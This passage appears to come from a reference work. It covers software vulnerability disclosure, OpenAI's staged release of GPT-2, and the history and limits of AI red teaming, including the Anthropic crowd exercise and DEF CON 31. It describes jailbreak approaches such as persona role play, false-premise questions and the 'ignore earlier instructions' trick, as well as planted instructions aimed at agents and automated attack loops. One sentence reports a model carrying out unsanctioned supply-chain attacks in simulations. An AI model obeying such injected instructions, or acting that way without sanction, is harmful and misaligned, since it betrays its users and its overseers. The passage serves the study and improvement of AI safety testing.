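Karger and Schell favoured publishing. They complained that managers of penetrated systems rarely let anyone release the details, and that this secrecy did nothing to stop a sophisticated attacker and delayed a proper solution. The National Bureau of Standards (1976) was more cautious in a report on operating-system security. Its guiding rule was not to increase the number of people who knew everything they needed for a break-in, so it left out many details, in some cases because no reasonable repair existed.

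MIT's own practice lay somewhere in between. The computer scientist Jerome Saltzer sent *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), a list of verified flaws still open on MIT's system, to 19 named people, including Schell. This worked because one memo could reach nearly everyone who could repair Multics, but it could not work for a network of thousands of computers from dozens of manufacturers.

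### CERT and the mailing lists

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that slowed or stopped several thousand computers, commonly estimated at a tenth of those then on the internet. System administrators had no central place to ask what was happening or how to stop it. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to fill that role. The team's coordination centre is known as CERT/CC.

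CERT/CC accepted reports of flaws in private and passed them to the manufacturer. It generally published an advisory only once there was a fix, and kept the details sparse to avoid helping attackers. Many administrators came to resent this. A manufacturer under no deadline could leave a flaw open for months or years, during which its customers didn't know they were exposed. When an advisory appeared, it often had too little detail for them to check whether their own machines were vulnerable.

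In 1993 some of these critics began posting full details of flaws on a public mailing list called Bugtraq, often with code that demonstrated the attack. They argued that intruders already traded such information among themselves, so secrecy mostly kept it from the victims. An administrator who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the affected program. They also thought that manufacturers fixed flaws quickly only when they would otherwise be embarrassed. A second list, Full Disclosure, opened in 2002 for people who found even Bugtraq too restrictive.

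Newspapers took up the argument in April 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, a free program that scanned a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to correct them. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins by people who lacked the skill to find the weaknesses themselves, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release. No such wave followed, though this is only weak evidence that the tool was harmless, because few organisations in 1995 could detect an intrusion. But SATAN contained no new attacks, and comparable scanners were already in circulation, so it gave a serious intruder little extra help.

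Two years later, in June 1997, the Pentagon ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 without warning the defenders. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using only techniques and software that anyone could get from the internet. After a long period of studying its targets from outside, the team gained full control of computers on more than 36 government networks, where it could alter accounts and forge emails. It also got into the systems of the US Pacific Command. The exercise included simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in nine cities. Many of the weaknesses the team used were common and publicly known, but administrators had not fixed them, so suppressing the tools would have done little to protect these networks.

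### The settlement

Around 2000 the two camps began to converge on a deadline. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy of telling the manufacturer about a flaw first and going public if it did not respond within five working days. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Microsoft was less willing to accept this. In an October 2001 essay, Scott Culp, the head of its security response centre, blamed "information anarchy" for a series of destructive worms and urged researchers to stop publishing working attack code.

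The compromise is coordinated disclosure, usually with an embargo of one to three months. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that has searched for flaws in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known limit and sets a much shorter one for flaws that attackers are already using. Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated" in 2010 in place of "responsible disclosure", which had implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible.

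Coordinated disclosure still relies on the threat of full disclosure. Without that threat, a manufacturer has little reason to fix a flaw quickly, which was the original complaint against CERT/CC.

### The evidence on disclosure

Eric Rescorla raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). A flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, and publishing it exposes everyone who hasn't installed the patch. In simplified form, his condition for disclosure to be worthwhile is:

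C(public) < p × [C(private) + C(public)]

Here p is the probability that attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw. C(private) is the damage they would do while only they knew about it, and C(public) is the damage done after everybody knows. If the two are equal, p has to exceed one half, but it could be far lower in a program with thousands of undiscovered flaws.

Rescorla could not observe p, so he looked for indirect evidence. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer in a given program as it aged. He examined government records of flaws in several products, including Windows NT 4.0 and the Solaris operating system, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. The data were compatible with a constant rate, which would mean that patching had not made the software noticeably safer.

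Rescorla's result depended partly on the software he chose and on rough records of when each flaw first entered the code. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter traced flaws more carefully in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They found that people reported fewer flaws in the original code over time, but the decline was slow. Half the flaws in that code survived for at least 2.6 years, even though developers were looking for them. The study answers Rescorla's question for one exceptionally careful project but leaves it open for most others.

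There is better evidence that disclosure makes manufacturers release patches faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security company SecurityFocus to compare how soon public and secret flaws were patched. At any given moment, a manufacturer that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Severe flaws were also patched faster. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that becomes public, but the finding fits what the Bugtraq camp had said from experience.

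Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras used data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers to find when malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had first appeared on those machines. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them, including 11 for which such use had not been reported before. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

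Both sides can cite this study. For ten months on average, a few attackers exploited flaws that their victims had no chance to fix, which is the harm that advocates of disclosure fear from secrecy. Publication then turned a small number of mostly targeted attacks into mass attacks. The figure for attacks after publication overstates the damage because it counts attempts, many of them against computers that had already been patched. The study also omits flaws that no attacker had found before publication, and Rescorla's argument depends on those cases.

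These studies support a temporary embargo better than they support permanent silence or immediate publication. Publication speeds up repair, which is a reason not to promise permanent silence, but it also attracts attackers, so a patch should come first if possible. The studies don't establish how long the delay should be. Releasing a patch also carries some risk, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and work out what the manufacturer changed.

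### What coordinated disclosure relies on

Coordinated disclosure needs a manufacturer that the researcher can identify and reach, a flaw that the manufacturer can fix, a way to send out the fix, and users who install it. In July 2001, many users had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier for a flaw in its web server software, and the Code Red worm infected some 359,000 computers through that flaw in less than 14 hours.

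Some weaknesses cannot be fully repaired. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) give the example of Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processor designs for which manufacturers can only block particular attacks and make others harder to carry out. They argue that many weaknesses in AI models are similarly hard to repair and may call for longer embargoes and coordination among more parties. OpenAI faced the practical question of whether the software rule suits AI at all with GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 researchers who found jailbreaks were still disputing where to report them.

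## GPT-2 in 2019: withholding a model and a theory of when publication helps

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI borrowed terms from software disclosure, even though GPT-2 was not a flaw in somebody else's product and there was no manufacturer to notify or patch to wait for. The dispute that followed led two Oxford researchers to ask when publishing dangerous research helps defenders.

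### The Malicious Use report

A year earlier, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and several non-profit groups had tried to start this debate in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They warned that AI would make attacks such as targeted phishing and propaganda cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale. They wanted AI developers to prioritize red teaming, above all in critical systems, and raised but did not answer the question of how red teams could share their findings without giving attack methods to bad actors.

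Brundage and colleagues proposed options instead of a rule on openness. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, share it only with trusted organisations, or let people use a model over the internet without giving them a copy. They pointed out that the less a publication contains, the more skill and computing power a reader needs to reproduce the result, which hinders attackers and honest researchers alike. They also warned that companies might cite misuse as a pretext for keeping secrets from competitors. OpenAI soon faced similar suspicions about its motives.

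### What OpenAI released and withheld

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included hand-picked samples and stated that a good one usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

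OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. OpenAI knew that some other laboratories could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

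In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch what people did with each. The dates and sizes below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Released with it |
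|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the unreleased versions, an early case of managed access in AI. Its template agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement took a long time to negotiate and that every additional partner made a leak more likely. In 2022 Stability AI tried to stage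 the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked 12 days after the public first got access to a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Hype and harm to research

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing had mostly reacted badly, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, made the same charge in a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, saying that by withholding the model, OpenAI inflated its importance, prevented anyone from checking it, and got to talk about saving the world.

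OpenAI had given the critics some grounds for this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that a few journalists had used the full model before the announcement while academics could not. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also objected that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without any analysis that outsiders could check.

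The other complaint was that secrecy would damage research. Scientists check a result by repeating it, and in this field they also build on each other's trained models. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and researchers with few resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying it.

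EFF thought the comparison with software disclosure was wrong because OpenAI had set no date for publication and no company could fix the public's tendency to believe well-written text. The staged release partly addressed the lack of a date, but OpenAI had no answer to the second objection.

CSET recalls that many people who worked on AI policy were more favourable, and welcomed an attempt to develop publication norms even if this model was not especially risky. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This is a reasonable argument for practising while the stakes are low. But if a developer describes a practice exercise as a danger, people may not believe later warnings,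 such as the one Anthropic gave when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### How long the delay lasted

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's students at Brown University, released a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy only worked if the model was hard to replicate. The computing for their copy was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students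 Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model of GPT-2's standard for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026).

### What OpenAI reported in November

OpenAI's partners had used the time to measure some of the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The 774-million version was a sound baseline because anyone could already download it. But a laboratory that always compares a model with its last release can end up making public a much more capable model through a series of small steps.

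A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did something close to red teaming. It trained copies of GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and showed that each could produce propaganda consistent with its ideology. This showed that the misuse was possible, but not that extremists would gain much from it, since they already write their own propaganda.

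The best defence available was software that recognises machine-written text. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output in tests. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, and one post in 100 comes from a machine. In 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people.

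Cohen had argued that withholding large models slowed the development of tools to detect their text, because the models themselves were the best detectors. The results only partly support this. Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's text more accurately with RoBERTa, a different kind of language model, than with a version of GPT-2 of equal capacity. Training RoBERTa for this required samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had been publishing since May. But without the full model, outsiders could not train it further and study the resulting text, which is harder to detect.

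OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing spam and phishing but nobody writing code for either. Those who talked about misuse showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, which makes it a mild example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

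This is weak evidence about the people most able to do harm. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. No one can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), Clark wrote that you can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

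### Shevlane and Dafoe's theory

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides in the GPT-2 dispute kept borrowing arguments from computer security. Gokaslan criticised the length of OpenAI's delay, noting that software researchers often wait only about a month. The builders of Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study the threat, said that attackers would build their own models anyway and that secrecy was no protection. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such arguments often held for software flaws, but that nobody had shown they held for AI.

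"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" proposes comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse the research with how much it helps people who want to stop them. The comparison leaves out accidents and the general benefits of open science, so a result that favours secrecy is not a complete case for it.

A publication doesn't help attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

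This is the most debatable part of the theory. It makes sense for a community trying to agree on a norm, but a laboratory that follows it alone takes on the disadvantages of withholding its work while others publish, as the Brown students did.

To use published research, an attacker must also come across it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who benefits depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford the computing to train one.

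Defenders, too, may already know what a publication contains. A program's developers learn where to look when someone reports one flaw among thousands, but defenders learn little from a warning that a text generator can write fake news, because that misuse is obvious. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

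Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a line of research instead of a single paper. One objection to withholding GPT-2 was that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but within months newer models let users specify details such as an article's title.

### Why people are harder to patch than software

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the patch usually removes it completely. Automatic updates deliver the patch to users, and fixing a website protects every visitor at once. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret helps less.

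Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks that a researcher published in 2003. He showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every affected building. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with one another. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The scam relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that a software update can't change. Companies can require a second confirmation before sending money, but each one has to make the change itself, train its staff and accept the delay. Warning the public about fake text can also do harm, because people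 may stop believing true reports.

Detection does not solve the problem, because forgers can train their systems to evade a published detector, and screening phone calls for artificial voices would mean monitoring ordinary conversations. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who might well have made the discovery without the publication, whereas a small-time fraudster would not have. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

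They support this with examples rather than measurements, and their view of software is rather optimistic, as the Code Red worm showed. Their argument also applies better to new capabilities, such as GPT-2's, than to jailbreaks of a model on its developer's own servers, because those jailbreaks are closer to software flaws.

### A worked example

The following formulas and figures are this reference's own illustration. Shevlane and Dafoe give no numbers.

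Harm added = N × (1 − p) × s × L

Harm removed = f × H

N is the number of readers with bad intent, and p is the share of them who already had the knowledge. For each of the others, publication raises the chance of a successful attack by s, and each success causes a loss of L. On the benefit side, H is the expected harm without a fix, and f is the share of that harm the fix prevents.

Suppose that 1,000 hostile readers see a publication and 90% of them already knew its contents. The other 100 each gain a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, so publication adds $1 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the weakness would cause $10 million of expected harm without publication. If it is a software flaw and publication leads to a fix that stops 80% of that harm, the fix prevents $8 million, and publication reduces expected harm by $7 million overall. If the weakness is in people's habits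 and the fix stops only 5%, it prevents $0.5 million, and publication increases expected harm by $0.5 million overall, even though the attackers are the same. Publication breaks even when the fix stops 10% of the harm.

The quantities are related. If few attackers know a method, p is low and H is probably low too, because there is little harm yet to prevent. Both count against publishing. The quantities also depend on timing, since f is higher and s is lower if researchers wait for a patch before publishing.

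L is the easiest to estimate, at least for fraud, where victims know what they lost, though nobody can put a price on lost trust in the news. Researchers can check f afterwards by counting repaired machines, but must guess it when deciding whether to publish. Nobody can measure N, p, s or H well. N and p depend on people who hide what they are doing, and OpenAI struggled to learn how far even friendly laboratories had got with their copies of GPT-2. Estimating s means measuring uplift, which red teams seldom do, and H is a forecast. An error in one of these can reverse the result. Publishing the software flaw would cost $2 million if there were 10,000 hostile readers instead of 1,000, and publishing the weakness in people's habits would save $0.4 million if there were only 100.

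## Anthropic's crowd exercise of 2022 and DEF CON 2023: what AI red teaming kept of the military method

Nobody could estimate the harm from publishing GPT-2, partly because few people had ever tried to misuse such a model while researchers watched. To collect evidence from such attempts, Anthropic, which later released the Claude chatbots, paid 324 people to attack its language models between November 2021 and June 2022. It then published 38,961 of their conversations. In 2023, more than 2,000 people made similar attacks in public at the DEF CON hacker conference.

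### How the crowd attacked

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited most of their attackers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. They asked workers to "make the AI behave badly". Workers chose their own topics and wrote a short description of each plan before starting. They then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers let workers decide what counted as "harmful" because they thought the term too subjective to define.

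The assistant ran on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions, and the workers did not know which one they had.

| Version | Safety measure | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one example conversation to show the format | Baseline |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as the plain version |
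| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and the worker sees only the two that a scoring model rates least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, often because it dodged the question |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training to write replies that the scoring model rates highly | Harder to attack as the model grew, according to the scoring model |

The scoring model had learned from the workers' choices between pairs of replies. It needed many examples, so nearly half of the attacks went to the largest prompted model.

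### What the scores showed

In the scoring model's ratings, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. This is the best-known finding, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained the RLHF models to get high scores from the same scoring model, so they were bound to do well, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

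The result for the prompted version is more convincing. In earlier tests with a fixed list of questions, Anthropic had found that example conversations made a model much less toxic. The example conversations made no visible difference against people who adapted to the model's answers, so the earlier tests had overstated their value as a safeguard.

Workers counted about 35% of their attacks as successful, but a success rate from such an exercise depends heavily on who is judging. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and their ratings often differed from each other and from the attackers'. Agreement was 0.32 on the five-point scale by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the original attacker's rating raised it to 0.55.

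The crowd also left gaps. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per set of conversations, so some reused one template with a few words changed. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included some Python. Anthropic's staff found in informal attacks that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked, but the published data doesn't include this type of attack. When a worker did get instructions for making a bomb, the researchers couldn't be sure the worker knew enough to judge them. The exercise measured whether a model would answer, but not uplift, meaning how much the answer would help someone cause harm.

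### Why Anthropic released the transcripts

Ganguli and colleagues published their arguments for and against releasing the data. They wanted to strengthen a norm of sharing what red teams learn. Other researchers could use the data to train filters or build automated attackers, and few could afford to collect it themselves. The crowd's pay alone came to at least $60,000, and Ganguli and colleagues estimated the full cost at ten times that or more. Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a smaller set of about 5,000 hostile conversations, had already proved useful to other researchers.

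Anthropic's researchers worried most that someone would use the transcripts to train a deliberately harmful model. The data might also reveal weaknesses in systems already in use, expose personal details or distress readers. The researchers also worried that people might pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

Anthropic's researchers cited GPT-4chan as a warning. An independent developer had trained that model in June 2022 on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. The example also weakens the case for secrecy, because the developer did this without Anthropic's data. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, many people who wanted an offensive chatbot already had what they needed.

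Anthropic withheld the scoring model, removed text that an automatic filter had flagged as personal information, and published everything else on a public website. The team had consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. The team still regretted having decided "in a vacuum" and asked for a neutral forum to discuss such cases.

Anthropic used the workers' choices to make its models safer. Outside the company, *MapExplorer* (2024) used a dataset that matches this one. It had a language model summarise the trick behind each attack so that researchers could devise new tests. Anyone can download the data, and Anthropic keeps no list of works that use it, so nobody can weigh the good uses against the bad ones.

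Researchers who released a similar collection two years later were more cautious. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) came with a public set of successful jailbreaks written by people. On legal advice, the researchers removed many of those about biological, chemical and computer attacks. They also deleted all the models' replies but kept the attackers' messages. Deleting the replies withholds what someone seeking a weapon would need, but the messages can still help someone who wants to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

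### DEF CON 31

The public exercise took place in Las Vegas in August 2023, with White House support. Three groups organised it: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to their announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The models came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible, such as making a model invent a mountain range or rank one group of people below another. Independent judges awarded points, and the three top scorers won graphics cards.

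Participants found it easiest to get the models to give wrong answers. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic and 61% for false geography, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. They also accepted more than half of the submissions for extracting protected information, such as a hidden credit card number. They accepted only 24% for getting a model to call some people less valuable than others, and 20% for getting it to excuse human rights violations. These figures don't measure how often a chatbot fails, because participants made only 2,702 submissions, far fewer than the number of conversations, and presumably chose the ones they thought had worked.

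The most reliable method was to ask a question that contained a false claim. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot answered as if it were. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, then the best-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Accounts of role play conflict. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the most successful strategies, while ITPro Today reports that it mostly failed. It may have worked for some tasks and not others.

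Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. The finding is useful but odd for a red team, because the person at risk is an ordinary user with a mistaken idea, and the harm doesn't require an attacker.

The organisers planned to give researchers a cleaned version of the data within weeks and to release everything a year later, in August 2024. The dataset did not show which company's model had written each reply. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra layers of protection, so readers could not tell which safeguards had worked. The eight competing companies might not have taken part without this anonymity.

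The next year's event was stricter. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that participants attacked a single model and had to show that it departed significantly from its documentation. One bad reply was no longer enough, because they had to prove that their input was statistically likely to cause the failure.

### Automated red teaming

Crowds are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use programs to write the attacks. Typically, an attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The program keeps the attacks that scored well, and the attacking model varies them in the next round.

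*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents a system that improves its opening lines in this way, develops the best ones into whole conversations that can include media other than text, and looks for better strategies during each conversation.

Repetition makes these programs powerful. If each attempt has a probability q of working, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

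1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and over 99% in 500. Rare successes also add up in large contests between people and models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, which are models that can act through other software, to break their rules. About one attempt in 30 worked, which produced more than 60,000 violations.

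A loop that keeps whatever scores well can get stuck on one weakness, much as the paid workers did with their templates. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the attacking model write as different characters, and reports more successful attacks than earlier methods without a loss of variety. The judge is a harder problem, because an attacking model that learns from its scores will find harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful, along with replies that really are harmful. CSET also points out that no automated tool can decide which kinds of failure are worth looking for.

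### How AI practice compares with the military conditions

Judging by Millennium Challenge, a red team needs freedom to act, independence, realistic conditions and somebody with a duty to respond. AI exercises have kept these to very different degrees.

Time and money limited the attackers at Anthropic and DEF CON, but nobody overruled them as exercise control had overruled Van Riper. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a study of six AI exercises by Feffer and colleagues, found that crowds with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a case from a contest run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in which a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an application in English. In Khmer, the first simple question was enough.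 The English attack would have counted as a failure under DEF CON's 50-minute limit.

Independence has been weaker. Anthropic designed its exercise, ran it on its own models and marked part of it with its own scoring model. DEF CON had independent judges, but staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, co-wrote its final report, and all the companies received it for review before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that red-teamers employed by a developer may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that a confidentiality agreement may stop them from speaking publicly about what they find. Outside experts often receive credits or prestige instead of a salary, which makes them only partly independent.

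Government institutes are further removed from the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. But it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so outsiders could not check much of its work. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants found at least one successful attack on every model. CAISI will receive the contestants' attack strategies, but its public summary describes them only in general terms.

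The strongest complaint about realism, made by Majumdar and colleagues, is that AI red teams test the model and neglect the system around it. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET heard most people use "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model with hostile prompts. Anthropic's exercise and the 2023 DEF CON exercise both fit that description. Red teaming has since moved some way towards testing whole systems. The contest that CAISI helped analyse used agents that read emails and websites where an attacker could plant instructions, and Singapore's used simulated applications.

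Some tests now treat the model itself as the adversary. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. War games have no close equivalent, since the red team at Millennium Challenge did not have to consider whether blue's own ships would attack unprompted.

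Acting on red-team findings is mostly voluntary, and a developer that ignored them would often face no formal penalty. Some developers do act. Anthropic trained its models on what the crowd found, and UK AISI reports that its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes. Van Riper, by contrast, got no response to the six copies of his report. The 2023 US executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, but the government has since rescinded it, as Gillespie and colleagues note. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is "performative" unless someone tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new ones.

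### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues made a related charge in 2024, that red teaming can be "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. The six exercises they examined differed in what they tested, who tested it and what counted as success. Only half led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic's 2022 exercise had a complete public dataset. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" its model.

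They think red teaming can be valuable, but object to offering it as an answer to every worry about AI. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer. The questions before the exercise include which version of the model they are testing and what level of risk is acceptable. Those afterwards include who may read the findings, why anything was withheld and who is responsible for fixing the problems. If Joint Forces Command had publicly answered such questions about Millennium Challenge, the dispute over that exercise would have been much shorter.

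Companies can reply that they do more in private than they publish, and Feffer and colleagues accept that this may be true, since they had only public sources. But outsiders cannot tell a thorough secret test from a poor one. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that AI safety and security will never be "solved", but they answer the sceptics with examples from Microsoft's own work on complete products. These show that a red team can find serious faults, though Microsoft chose which examples to publish.

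Gillespie and colleagues question who does the red teaming and whose values guide it. They compare it with early social media moderation, when companies relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful and underestimated the abuse of women and minorities. Recruiting a wider range of people helps, and DEF CON's organisers brought in 220 community college students and others whom technology companies seldom consult. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own mistreatment for a company's benefit can become exploitative.

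They also worry about psychological harm to people who spend their days provoking vile replies. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by letting reviewers preview and skip disturbing conversations. In its survey, reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and we can infer little from it about someone who does such work full-time for years. In their essay, Gillespie and colleagues draw on parallels with moderation and do not claim to have measured harm among red-teamers.

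### Should AI red teaming be a branch of cybersecurity?

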